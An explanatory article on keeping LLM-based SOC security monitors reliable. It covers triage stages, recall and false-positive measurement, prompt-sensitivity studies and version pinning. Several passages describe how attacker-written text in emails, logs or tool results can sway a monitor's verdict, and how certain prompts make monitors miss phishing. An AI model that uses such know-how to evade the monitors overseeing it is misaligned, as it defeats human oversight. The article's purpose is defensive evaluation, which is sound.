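# Keeping LLM-based security monitors reliable: prompt changes, model changes and attacks on the monitor

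## What an LLM security monitor does and how its failures are counted

An LLM security monitor uses a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The monitor reads security evidence, such as emails, files, source code, logs and alerts from other security tools, and returns a verdict, a summary or a recommended action. It usually works inside a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems and respond to alerts. Its main task there is triage, which means deciding which alerts to dismiss, which to investigate and in what order.

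Security operations centers (SOCs) use LLMs because they receive more alerts than their analysts can read. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that face thousands of alerts a day with a service window of one to five minutes. Most alerts are harmless, and a monitor that correctly dismisses them gives analysts more time for the rest. But if it dismisses a real attack, analysts no longer see it, because they have no reason to reopen a closed alert.

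### One alert, from collection to action

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, which Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou presented at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes one monitor in enough detail to trace a single alert through it. The researchers worked as entry-level analysts in a university security operations center (SOC), then built the monitor, called the SOC AI Companion. It is an agent, meaning an LLM that can call software tools and act on the results. It runs gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with published weights, on the SOC's own machines so that sensitive logs stay inside the network.

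**Collection.** The alert came from an intrusion detection system, which compares network traffic with known attack patterns. Traffic from an internal machine to an outside address matched a pattern for a backdoor's command-and-control channel, through which an attacker directs a compromised machine. A detection rule, not the LLM, triggered the alert, so an attack that matches no rule never reaches this kind of monitor. Operators can further limit which alerts the LLM triages. Microsoft's triage agent skips alerts that an organisation's tuning rules have already resolved, and the agent in Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* accepts filters by rule, log type or user. Google's agent also waits five minutes by default so that late events can arrive.

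**Parsing.** Software then converts raw records into a common set of fields. Zhao and colleagues keep the address, port, protocol, process, file hash and network behaviour, and map the labels of different products onto one scheme. Fields that the parser drops never reach the model. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview of a service that standardises data on arrival for detection rules, investigations and agents, so one faulty parser could affect all three.

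**The context** is all the text the model receives for a decision: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the alert, and whatever tools and memory add. The Companion's system prompt describes a typical ticket, sets out the steps and fixes the format of the report. It also states that tickets usually concern an outside address "that is deemed malicious". This favours one answer before any evidence arrives, and small differences in wording can affect the model's answer. Analysts can edit this prompt from the chat screen. They can also add to the context of Microsoft's agent by correcting an email verdict and saving the explanation as a "lesson", which the agent applies to similar emails later.

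The **triage verdict** is the monitor's decision on one item, such as benign, suspicious or malicious. Google's agent makes an early decision from the alert's details and metadata, and stops investigating if it rates the alert as low risk. An attack with ordinary-looking metadata would therefore not be investigated further. The Companion gives its verdict only in the final report.

The Companion investigates an alert by alternating between reasoning and tool calls, using each result to choose the next query. For this alert, it searched Splunk, a log platform, for traffic between the two addresses. It then queried VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many antivirus engines; 17 of 95 engines flagged the domain and none flagged the address. It found the machine's internal address in Microsoft Sentinel logs, the device name in network records, and the device's owner in the organisation's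 directory. The published system prompt tells the model to wait while a person runs the internal lookups, but in this trace the agent ran them itself, so the prompt and the trace probably come from different versions of the system.

**Summary.** The agent's report described the domain as a confirmed command-and-control host and concluded that an attacker had likely compromised the machine. Its narrative mentions the 17 detections, but the clean result for the address appears only among the tool results. An analyst who reads just the narrative would be more certain than the evidence justifies.

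The Companion recommended isolating the machine and blocking the domain and address, and left the decision to the analyst. Other monitors act on their own. Microsoft's agent resolves alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves those it classifies as real open for an analyst. If it misclassifies a real attack as a false alarm, resolving the alert can hide the attack.

At each of these stages the operator, the supplier and the attacker can affect different things:

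| Stage | Operator controls | Model provider or product vendor controls | Attacker can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Log sources, detection rules, filters | Supported alert types | The email, file, code or network request |
| Parsing | Choice of fields, own parsers | Parsers built into the product | File names, subject lines, command lines |
| Context | System prompt, order of evidence, saved lessons | Any built-in instructions | Any text that survives parsing |
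| Verdict | Which verdicts close an alert | The model's weights and refusal behaviour | Nothing directly, but the text above can sway it |
| Investigation | Tools and permissions | How the model chooses and uses tools | Text in logs, web pages and domain registrations that tools return |
| Summary | Report template, human review | How the model selects and phrases | Passages that the report quotes |
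| Action | Approval rules, permissions | Actions that the product offers | Nothing directly |

The provider's share depends on who runs the model. The university SOC has its own copy of gpt-oss, so OpenAI cannot alter it. Customers of Microsoft's newer security platform have less control because the platform selects models by quality, reliability, latency and cost, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview*.

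The share of the monitor's input that comes from the attacker is largest in email. Microsoft's email agent analyses the body of a reported message, opens its attachments and links in a protected environment, and examines screenshots. The sender wrote nearly all of that material and can tailor it to the monitor.

### Recall, false positives and the trouble with accuracy

Four ratios describe how well a monitor sorts attacks from harmless items:

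- Recall is the share of real attacks that the monitor flags. The rest are misses.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks.
- Accuracy is the share of all items that the monitor judges correctly.

Product documentation uses some of these words differently. When Microsoft's agent labels an alert "False Positive", the label means that the detection rule raised a false alarm. If the alert was a real attack, the monitor has produced a miss. A product dashboard's count of "false positives" may therefore be a count of closed alerts, including any misses.

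Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real attacks and 9,980 are harmless. Version A of its monitor has 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. Version B, perhaps created because someone asked for fewer false alarms, has 85% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| Per day | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 19 | 17 |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless alerts flagged | about 200 | about 100 |
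| Accuracy | about 98.0% | about 99.0% |
| Precision | about 9% | about 15% |

Version B is a percentage point more accurate but misses three times as many attacks. It makes about 100 fewer errors on harmless alerts and two more on attacks, and accuracy counts every error equally. A program that dismissed all 10,000 alerts would miss every attack, yet its accuracy would be 99.8%, higher than that of either version.

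Precision also improves, so a team that tracked only accuracy and precision would see only improvement. At five minutes per alert, version B's 100 fewer false alarms do save analysts more than eight hours of work a day. Whether that is worth two more missed attacks depends on what the attacks can do and which other defences might still catch them. To judge this trade-off, the operator needs to see recall and the false-positive rate separately.

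Only 1 alert in 500 is an attack, so even a 2% false-positive rate produces about ten false alarms for every attack the monitor flags. Version A's low precision therefore doesn't by itself mean that the monitor is bad. Precision depends on the share of alerts that are attacks, so it would differ between SOCs even if recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same.

Recall is also the hardest of these figures to measure from daily work. Analysts find false alarms when they review flagged alerts, but they rarely review the alerts that the monitor dismissed. To estimate recall, the operator needs either cases whose true answer is already known or people to check a sample of the dismissed alerts.

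### When the monitor gives no verdict, or a different one each time

A refusal occurs when the model declines to analyse an item and the monitor produces no verdict. Models may decline to handle malicious code and phishing text, so refusals may not be spread evenly across attacks and harmless items. Leaving refusals out of the count can make a monitor considerably overstate its recall. If it refuses 2 of the day's 20 attacks and flags 17 of the other 18, recall is 94% among the attacks it judged but 85% among all attacks. The second figure is the one that matters to the SOC, unless a person reviews every refused item. The refusal rate therefore belongs beside recall, with separate values for attacks and harmless items.

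Items can also go without a verdict because of usage limits. Google's agent does not automatically analyse alerts beyond its limit, and it has no queue for investigations. When many alerts arrive at once, some attacks might get no automatic investigation, and an operator who counts only completed investigations would not notice.

Run-to-run variation means that the same model, prompt and input can give different outputs each time. To measure it, the operator runs the same item several times and records how often the verdict changes. If the monitor flags an attack in 7 of 10 runs, a single test run will probably record a success, but in live use, where the monitor reads each alert once, it would miss such an attack about three times in ten. Google Cloud lists repeated investigations of one alert as separate entries, so operators can compare them.

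### What the published figures measure

By late 2026 several large security vendors were selling monitors of this kind, and most of their published figures measure something other than recall.

Microsoft made Perception, its platform of security agents, generally available on 17 November 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Its triage agent grew out of an earlier agent for reported phishing emails. Microsoft says the triage agent now covers about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue of Defender, its security product. The agent reaches a verdict on those alerts, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the verdicts are right. A second agent investigates confirmed threats in more depth. Playbooks, which are prepared sequences of agent work, can start automatically under conditions the customer sets, but Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026)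 reports that security teams must approve high-impact actions.

Microsoft claimed that the earlier phishing agent identified 6.5 times more malicious alerts and improved verdict accuracy by 77%. Both figures mean little without a baseline. If accuracy rose by 77% relative to its starting value, it must have started at or below about 56%, since it can't exceed 100%. If 77% of the errors disappeared, accuracy could have started at any level. Under either reading, the share of phishing emails that the agent misses is unknown.

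Google's agent is also generally available. Google reports that it had investigated over 5 million alerts by June 2026 and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026, *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*). The agent's verdicts can be used to close alerts automatically, and a preview feature connects agents to fixed response procedures that can contain an attack.

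CrowdStrike comes closest to reporting how often its agent is correct. CrowdStrike (2025) reported that its triage agent, Charlotte AI, agreed with the decisions of the company's own analysts more than 98% of the time, and a CrowdStrike datasheet calls this "+98% accuracy". Agreement equals accuracy only if the analysts are always right, and even then it does not measure recall. With the mix of alerts in the example above, a program that dismisses everything would agree with perfect analysts 99.8% of the time. CrowdStrike's alerts may well contain a larger share of real attacks, but without knowing that share, nobody can work out from the agreement rate how many attacks the agent misses. CrowdStrike also claims that the agent saves more than 40 hours a week, which it calculated by multiplying the average number of alerts by an estimated five minutes each, rather than by measuring the time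 saved. At that rate, 40 hours corresponds to 480 alerts.

In November 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced the general availability of investigations in which several agents simultaneously examine devices, identities, cloud services and networks. Customers choose how much each agent may do alone, from needing human approval for its steps to acting fully autonomously.

Zhao and colleagues report that their own system grades alerts as low, medium, high or critical with 94.2% accuracy. Accuracy counts all wrong grades equally, so grading a critical alert as low counts the same as grading a medium alert as high.

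Banstola and colleagues timed themselves handling eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the Companion. They report that the Companion saved about 40% of the time, though the times in their table add up to a saving closer to 36%. The saving depended heavily on which method came first. The Companion cut the total time by 56% on the four tickets they first did by hand, but by 4% on the four they first did with the Companion. Whoever handles a ticket a second time already knows the answer, and alternating the order only partly corrects for that with so few tickets. The researchers were also testing their own tool, a bias they acknowledge. The study is good evidence that such a monitor can do an entry-level analyst's routine work, but it does not estimate how often the monitor would miss an attack.

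### Three reasons why a monitor starts to miss attacks

A fall in recall tells the operator that something is wrong but not what. Three causes need different repairs.

The prompt may have changed, whether through an edit to the system prompt, a saved lesson or an analyst's extra instruction, all of which alter what the model has to follow. In one of the university's tickets, a rule had flagged a possible SQL injection, an attempt to slip database commands into a web request. The Companion relied on the matching rule and on VirusTotal, called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the host. After an analyst told it to check the actual traffic, it found a request for an image whose file name contained the word "Reverse", which the rule had matched as a database function, and changed its verdict to a likely false alarm. The alert and the model were the same both times, but this was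 not a clean test of wording, because the new instruction also sent the agent to evidence it had not weighed properly before. The added instruction corrected a false alarm in this case, but another could lead the agent to dismiss a real attack.

The model may have changed while the prompt stayed the same. The operator may have installed a new version, or the provider may have replaced or adjusted the model behind a service, in which case the operator's change log has no record of the change.

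The input may also be hostile. In that case, the prompt and the model are unchanged, but the evidence contains text that an attacker wrote to influence the verdict. The fix is to change how the monitor handles untrusted text, and going back to last month's version may not help.

The operator can often tell these causes apart by replaying a missed attack. The operator first runs it several times on the current version, because run-to-run variation alone can produce a single miss. If the misses persist, the operator tries the old prompt with the current model, then the current prompt with the old model if it is still available. Finally, the operator removes the suspicious text from the evidence and changes nothing else. If the monitor catches the attack after one of these changes, that change points to the cause. If none of them helps, the fault may lie in a parser or tool, or the monitor may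 never have caught this kind of attack.

Sometimes either of two steps would correct the monitor's verdict. A sentence planted in an email might fool the monitor under the new prompt but not the old one, so restoring the old prompt or deleting the sentence would work. The operator then has two faults to repair, because a different sentence may still fool the monitor under the old prompt.

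## Test how much the prompt changes what is detected

An operator can run the same labelled cases under several prompts to see how much the verdicts depend on the wording, and so find a faulty prompt before it leads to a missed attack. Security teams already test detection rules this way, and a system prompt does much the same job.

A conventional rule sets which signals count and how strong they must be to trigger an alert. A system prompt sets similar criteria in ordinary language. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) prints one in full. The prompt tells the model to triage alerts for a large fleet of production machines and a corporate network. It lists harmless activity that can look suspicious, such as nightly backups, travel and engineers using emergency access during an incident. It also limits the model to three verdicts (malicious, benign or needs review),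 each with a confidence between 0 and 1. In the basic setup, software closes any alert that the model labels benign with a confidence of 0.7 or more.

Each of these choices can change recall. The list of harmless activity could help an attacker who has taken over an on-call engineer's account. Without the "needs review" verdict, the model would have to put borderline alerts in one of the other two classes. Changing the prompt can also change which alerts reach the 0.7 threshold, because the model itself generates the confidence figure.

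A prompt can also tell the model how much each kind of error matters. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested one prompt with the sentence "A missed phishing email is worse than a false positive" and another that discouraged "excessive verification". If a prompt leaves this out, the model's training determines how it balances misses against false alarms.

### What happened when only the role changed

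Litvak's benchmark, PhishNChips, tests an email agent that decides whether a user should follow the link in a message. It contains 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones, all synthetic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote the phishing texts around real malicious links from two public feeds. 11 models judged every email under each of 10 prompts, for a total of 220,000 verdicts.

Six of the prompts mainly vary the model's role. These are their results, averaged over the 11 models:

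| Emphasis of the prompt | Phishing missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance of safety and productivity | 30% | 30% |
| Trust in workplace mail | 37% | 32% |
| Helpfulness | 40% | 36% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency | 55% | 26% |

Much of the difference between the prompts is in how readily the monitor blocks mail. The security prompt missed little phishing but blocked more than half of the legitimate mail, as lowering a detection threshold would. This does not explain all of the difference, because the helpfulness prompt missed more phishing than the balanced prompt and also blocked more legitimate mail.

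GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024, had the widest range of miss rates. It missed 97% of the phishing with the efficiency prompt and under 1% with the security prompt. But with the security prompt, it also appears to have blocked about 83% of legitimate mail, based on Litvak's numbers.

The range probably also exaggerates how much rewording would affect a SOC's monitor, because a SOC's prompt normally names its task and four of the six tested prompts never mention phishing. In the minimal one, for example, the model is asked only whether the user should click and has to infer that the question is about safety. But the security and balanced prompts both mention phishing, and their results still differed by 23 percentage points in missed phishing and 27 in blocked legitimate mail.

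The six prompts also came with different user messages, the text that accompanies each email, so the table does not isolate the system prompt. Litvak therefore ran a smaller experiment on two Gemini models, combining a neutral or security-minded system prompt with a neutral or security-minded user message. Gemini 3 Flash gave these recall figures:

| | Neutral user message | Security-minded user message |
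|---|---|---|
| Neutral system prompt | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Security-minded system prompt | 98.5% | 85.7% |

The security-minded message raised recall by 14.6 points under one system prompt and lowered it by 12.8 points under the other. The study reports the average of these two effects, 0.9 points, which makes the message look unimportant. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same reversal, with a gain of 26.0 points and a loss of 4.7. Two instructions that each improve recall alone may do worse together, so an operator has to test the combination that will run. The experiment reports only recall, so it doesn't show whether the second instruction also reduced false positives.

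### Why a prompt tuned to one signal fails

Litvak next wrote prompts that focus on specific signals. One tells the model to compare the sender's domain with the link's domain and to base its decision "primarily" on whether they match. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini reached 93.7% recall at a 3.8% false-positive rate, compared with an average recall of 32.8% under the six role prompts.

This signal separated phishing from legitimate emails unusually well in the test set. The two domains matched in 984 of the 1,000 legitimate emails, while the study reports only 73 phishing emails with matching domains. If the other 927 phishing emails all had mismatched domains, as the description implies, a few lines of code that blocked every mismatch would have done about as well as the best models, with 92.7% recall and a 1.6% false-positive rate. A high score on this test set is therefore weak evidence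 that a model can judge anything else in an email.

A signal helps only to the extent that it is more common in attacks than in harmless items. Here the sender's domain and the link's domain differed in about 93% of phishing mail and 1.6% of legitimate mail. The phishing share falls when attackers use one domain for both, and the legitimate share rises when colleagues send each other links to outside services. If the two shares became equal, a verdict based on this signal alone would be no better than chance.

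In Litvak's tests, average recall under the domain prompt was 43.1% on the 73 phishing emails with matching domains, against 84.6% on the rest. GPT-4o-mini's recall fell from 98.7% to 30.1%. The minimal prompt, which does not mention domains, had higher recall on these emails (81.2%) than on the others (54.9%). The instruction to rely on domains evidently made the models miss many emails they could otherwise detect.

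The study also tested the opposite case, using 100 legitimate emails whose links led to a different domain, as calendar invitations and shared documents often do. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them, compared with a false-positive rate of 3.8% on the main test set. Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model, blocked 89%, compared with 1.1%. So this prompt can fail without any attacker adapting to it, possibly just because it is moved to a company that uses many outside services.

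The models' written explanations fit this account. Litvak analysed 281 of the longer responses in which a model had let a domain-matched phishing email through. The study reports that 98% cited matching domains as evidence of legitimacy, but its breakdown puts explanations that cite domain consistency at only 65%. A model's explanation also may not reflect what produced its verdict, so the comparison of recall between prompts is stronger evidence.

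### The same repair costs more on some models

Litvak tried to fix the domain prompt by adding that the model could block an email with matching domains if the content or request looked suspicious. Recall on the 73 difficult emails rose for 10 of the 11 models, but the trade-offs varied widely.

| Model | Recall on domain-matched phishing | Gain in recall | Legitimate mail blocked | Added false positives |
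|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 50.7 points | 2.8% | 2.6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.7% | 46.6 points | 8.2% | 4.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.9% | 32.9 points | 67.6% | 65.0 points |

Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, treated the permission almost as an order to be suspicious. A prompt that works well on one model therefore needs retesting before use on another.

The study also reran ten emails that had got past three models under the repaired prompt. This time the models let through 9, 9 and 7 of the ten. These rates are a poor estimate of how often the models miss phishing in general, because the emails were chosen for having already got through. The rerun is more useful as a warning that verdicts can change by chance. Five of the 30 verdicts changed even though the prompt was the same and the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the output,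 was zero.

Litvak also reports that narrow instructions can cut the recall of capable models by up to 19 points. Claude Haiku's recall fell the most, from an average of 94.6% under the six role prompts to 75.4% under the domain prompt. But Haiku blocked 81.2% of legitimate mail under the role prompts, and the published figures imply that it blocked about 2.6% under the domain prompt. Many operators would accept the lower recall in exchange for fewer false positives. The best-scoring signal-based prompt for Haiku gave 90.9% recall at a 7.1% false-positive rate, so focusing Haiku on signals did not have to lower its recall by 19 points.

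Only 4 of the 110 combinations of model and prompt looked attractive for deployment. That count depends on a score that Litvak designed:

score = recall² × 1 / (1 + (false-positive rate / 10%)⁵)

The fifth power makes the penalty steep once the false-positive rate passes 10%. At 90% recall, raising that rate from 5% to 20% cuts the score from 79% to 2.5%. The four chosen combinations scored above 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the domain prompt scored 79.7%, but it had 90.2% recall and a 4.6% false-positive rate, and a team with different priorities might well prefer it. The score can also overrate a combination. The top one had a 5% false-positive rate, which would mean about 500 false alarms a day in a SOC with 9,980 harmless daily alerts.

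A single researcher built the PhishNChips test set, wrote the prompts and designed the score. Half of the emails are phishing, a far larger share than in real mail, and the models did not see the sender-authentication results that a mail system can supply. Each model's published best result comes from whichever optimised prompt scored highest on the same 2,000 emails, so it is probably somewhat optimistic. The headline figure of 97% comes from GPT-4o-mini, which is now more than two years old, but several other models also missed over 90% of phishing with the efficiency prompt. The study did not test slower models built for extended reasoning. Its results are a strong reason for operators to test their prompts, though they are a poor guide to how much any particular monitor will vary.

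### The dependence also appears in alert triage

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of organising an investigation, giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the same 1,247 SOC alerts and the same search tools each time. The best approach caught 59.6% of the 225 attack-related alerts and the worst about 30%. All five approaches caught 32 of these alerts, and all five missed 26. Whether the other 167 were caught depended on how the investigation was organised.

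Extra instructions to be careful did not reliably help. When the model reviewed its own decision before finishing, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 correct ones into errors. When it wrote and answered its own checking questions, it corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

The researchers then built a system that explicitly treats missed attacks as worse than false alarms. It can escalate an alert on concrete evidence of an attack, but it can dismiss one only on positive evidence that the activity is harmless or after a sufficiently complete search. It missed 3.1% of the attack-related alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The new system also split the work among several agents, so the evidence rule alone may not explain these results. Comparing the five original approaches doesn't isolate the effect of wording either, because they also differed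 in their steps and tool budgets and ran only once on each alert. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, so results could differ for other attacks.

### Wrong reasoning and rejected labels

The scoring method can also cause a measured difference between prompts. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) shows this in a test of insider-threat detection, the search for employees who steal or leak data. A simulator produced 51 days of data for an imaginary company, with 2,904 logins, messages, file movements and other records, of which 106 belong to threats. An LLM first triaged employees in seven-day windows, escalating those with at least two suspicious signals. It then investigated each escalated employee and gave a verdict.

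There are only three threat subjects. One of them, a careless employee who exposed a credential, shows a single signal, and the triage rule filters that case out. The main scores are therefore based on two people.

Flynt scores each stage with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Eight of the ten models scored 0.80 at triage. Each escalated both threat subjects and one innocent employee, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision of two thirds. At the verdict stage, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 rose to 1.0 while the other six stayed at 0.80, a difference that a test of triage alone would have missed.

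The whole gap comes from one employee, whose account an attacker had accessed after a phone call (vishing). Devstral and Opus cleared him because the suspicious login did not match his usual devices, while the other six models flagged him. This is a good reason to score triage and verdicts separately, but one case is not enough to rank the models. Models with equal verdict scores differed even more. Llama 3.3 70B also scored 0.80 on verdicts, yet it had flagged 39 of 48 innocent employees during a period with no threats.

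Flynt compared an official prompt, which lists the rules and the permitted names for each suspicious behaviour, with two alternatives. One expressed the same criteria in conversational prose, without the lists. The other put worked examples before the rules. Flynt tested Devstral and Opus with the prose version, and two models from the lower group, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with both alternatives.

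Verdict F1 did not change for any model under any prompt. Scores for naming behaviours fell under the prose version because the scorer accepted only exact matches with the official list. Haiku invented 23 labels and Sonnet invented 17. Devstral reasoned correctly about a three-stage theft of files but wrote "data_hoarding" instead of "host_data_hoarding", so the scorer recorded that it had failed to reconstruct the theft. Opus correctly identified the victim of the phone attack and the suspicious login that followed, but the scorer did not accept its label and marked the attack as undetected.

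Sonnet and Haiku flagged the victim as a suspect under both the official prompt and the prose version, an error that a more lenient scorer would not remove. Flynt treats their failure to register the phone attack under the prose version as a real loss of detection, but the evidence for that is thin because both models had already misjudged the victim under the official prompt. One of Haiku's rejected labels was "vishing_attack_on_peer", which suggests that at least part of the loss again came from how the label was worded.

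The version with worked examples restored the lost credit. But its examples covered the same two scenarios as the test, so the models may have copied a pattern. The actual decisions also changed slightly, in a way that verdict F1 did not show. Under this version, Sonnet and Haiku each flagged two innocent employees in the threat-free period, up from one each.

In a live monitor, a correct finding can still be missed if its label is rejected. For example, a response procedure that starts only on the label "host_data_hoarding" won't start if the model reports the same behavior under another name. The operator can fix this by restricting the output to a fixed list of labels or by mapping synonyms to that list. Neither fix would help if the model mistakes the victim for the attacker.

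### Is prompt sensitivity partly an artefact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring creates much of the prompt sensitivity that researchers have reported. They ran seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 paraphrased prompt templates for each. They scored the models both conventionally, by looking for an exact format or comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and with a second LLM that judged whether an answer had the right meaning. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point under the LLM judge.

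That is convincing evidence about averages, but the same study found that individual answers were less consistent. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each set, under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, at least one paraphrase changed the result. On the set with the least agreement, only 52% of the questions had consistent results.

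Such changes can cancel out in an average. A monitor could keep 90% recall after a rewording and still miss a different tenth of the attacks. The stable average is of little use to an organisation if the newly missed attacks include the ones that matter most to it. A model can also be robust to a paraphrase but respond strongly to a new policy. Hua and colleagues kept the task the same in all their templates, while Litvak changed the role, the stated costs and the favoured signals.

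Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute much of prompt sensitivity to incomplete prompts. Using small versions of Meta's Llama, they compared ten prompts with no task description against ten that stated the task and the possible labels. When the basic Llama 3.1 judged whether film reviews were positive, the fuller prompts raised mean accuracy from 69% to 85% and reduced the standard deviation from 7.3 to 4.3 points. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the standard deviation fell from 14.4 points to 0.6. In news classification, though, the fuller prompts often did worse. Adding two solved examples for each class gave the most consistent improvement.

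An operator can apply this result by stating the task in the prompt, listing every permitted verdict and including a few solved cases. The result may also explain part of the PhishNChips range, since four of the six role prompts didn't tell the model that the question was about phishing. Pecher and colleagues tested no current large models, so it is uncertain how much this approach helps with them.

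Other evidence suggests that changes in wording or format can affect a model's output even when a human reader would see no difference. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites earlier studies in which such changes shifted the scores that models gave. It also cites a finding that the effects of formatting correlate only weakly between models, so a layout that suits one model may not suit its replacement.

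Rigid scoring cannot explain the widest range in PhishNChips. GPT-4o-mini returned a readable one-or-zero verdict in 99.9% of cases, so almost all of its 97% miss rate came from clear decisions to proceed. The objection is stronger for Llama 4 Scout, because the parser could not read about a fifth of its outputs and other models had to interpret them. The critics are probably right that many published figures overstate how much harmless paraphrases affect average accuracy. A SOC still has reason to run the test, because it needs to know which attacks its own prompt misses.

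### A procedure for testing prompt variants

1. Write down the policy that the prompt must carry out: the role, the relative cost of a miss and a false alarm, the signals that deserve attention and the permitted verdicts. Set the highest false-positive rate that analysts can handle.

2. Collect labelled attacks and harmless items, and divide them into a tuning set, a selection set and a final set. Keep all items from one attack campaign in the same set, since near-copies would make the later results look too good. Include cases in which a favoured signal misleads, such as phishing with matching domains and legitimate mail with outside links.

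3. Develop the candidate prompts on the tuning set alone. For each candidate, write about eight versions with the same policy in different words, and ask a colleague whether all of them would lead an analyst to the same decisions. A version that changes the role or the cost of errors counts as a separate candidate.

4. Make further versions that each change one detail of order or format. Reverse the list of verdicts, move the alert before or after its supporting evidence, or replace a structured record with plain sentences.

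5. Run every version on the selection set with the same model, settings and tools, and repeat each run at least five times to separate run-to-run variation from the effect of wording. Eight versions, five runs and 1,000 cases make 40,000 verdicts. At roughly 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per alert, the amount that the cheapest approach used in the study by Tsegai and colleagues, that comes to 200 million tokens. A team with a smaller budget can run everything once and repeat only the leading candidates, including their worst versions.

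6. Score the output with the parser that the live monitor uses, and count refusals and unreadable answers separately. Then have a person check a sample of rejected answers for correct findings under the wrong label. If an LLM does this checking, vary its prompt too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tests the judge's prompt separately from the prompt that produces the answers, because each can distort a different part of the result.

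7. Compare the versions case by case. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) pairs results from two prompts on otherwise identical trials and reports both signed and absolute differences. Suppose a new wording catches ten attacks that the old one missed and misses ten that the old one caught. The signed difference is zero, while the absolute difference is 20 attacks.

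8. Report the average, the spread and the worst version, for recall and for the false-positive rate. Break recall down by type of attack as well, since a good total can hide a complete failure on a rare one.

Comparing prompts by their worst-performing wording can change which one a team chooses. Suppose a team tests two candidate prompts, each in five equivalent wordings, on 200 attacks, and all ten wordings stay within the false-positive limit.

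| Recall over five wordings | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 91.0% | 89.6% |
| Best wording | 96% | 91% |
| Worst wording | 77% | 88% |
| Spread | 19 points | 3 points |

Candidate A has the better average, and its best wording would catch ten more attacks than B's best. But a rewording that looked harmless to a colleague made A catch 38 fewer of the 200 attacks. Chance alone could explain B's spread across wordings but is very unlikely to explain A's, because the standard error of 90% recall measured on 200 attacks is about two points.

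The monitor will run only one wording, so A's best version is a reasonable choice if the team can freeze the text and test every edit. If analysts regularly add instructions or saved lessons, B is safer, because small changes to its text have done less damage. The team should also look at the attacks that A's worst wording missed, because they may reveal an ambiguity in the policy that a clearer sentence would remove.

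Once the team has chosen a prompt, it runs that exact prompt on the final set. The best of many versions scored highest on the selection set partly by luck, so the final set gives a fairer estimate of its recall. If the team edits the prompt in response to the result, it has used the final set for tuning and needs new cases for the next estimate.

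## Pin the model, the prompt and everything else that shapes a verdict

A recall figure applies only to the configuration that produced it. It may no longer hold if a colleague changes the output format or the provider points the model's name at a newer version, even if the prompt stays the same. Operators prevent unplanned changes by pinning, which means fixing each component to an exact version. They list the versions in a configuration record, which covers everything that can change a verdict and has its own version number.

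### A sample configuration record

This sample describes an imaginary monitor for emails that employees report as suspicious. The monitor uses an Anthropic model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. For each field, the right-hand column gives an example of a changed verdict that the field could explain.

| Field | Entry in record 41 | Changed verdict it could explain |
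|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | `claude-sonnet-5` | Many unrelated kinds of email get different verdicts |
| System prompt | Version 17 | The monitor dismisses borderline payment requests that it used to flag |
| Message template | Version 6, email body cut at 20,000 characters | The monitor misses a malicious link near the end of a long email |
| Decoding settings | API version 2026-10-21, at most 1,500 output tokens, temperature not accepted | Long answers break off before the verdict |
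| Output schema | Version 4: benign, suspicious or malicious, with a confidence from 0 to 1 | Software rejects a correct finding because its label is not on the list |
| Tool definitions | Version 8: link lookup and attachment scanner | The agent stops looking up links inside attachments |
| Reference data and index | Supplier list of 1 December, index build 12 | The monitor mistakes a real supplier for an impostor |
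| Saved lessons | Set 23 | The monitor dismisses phishing that resembles an email an analyst once cleared |
| Log and email parsers | Email parser 3.2 | The model never sees a suspicious reply address |
| Verdict thresholds | Close if benign with a confidence of at least 0.7 | The model gives the same answer, but software now closes the alert |
| Provider-side filters | Default settings, last checked on 1 December | The provider blocks emails that contain malicious code |
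| Fallback | None; failed requests go to an analyst | Verdicts change only during outages |

The message template is the fixed layout that software fills with each email's details, and the output schema is the structure the answer must follow. Tool definitions are the names and descriptions the model uses to choose a tool, so rewording one can change an investigation.

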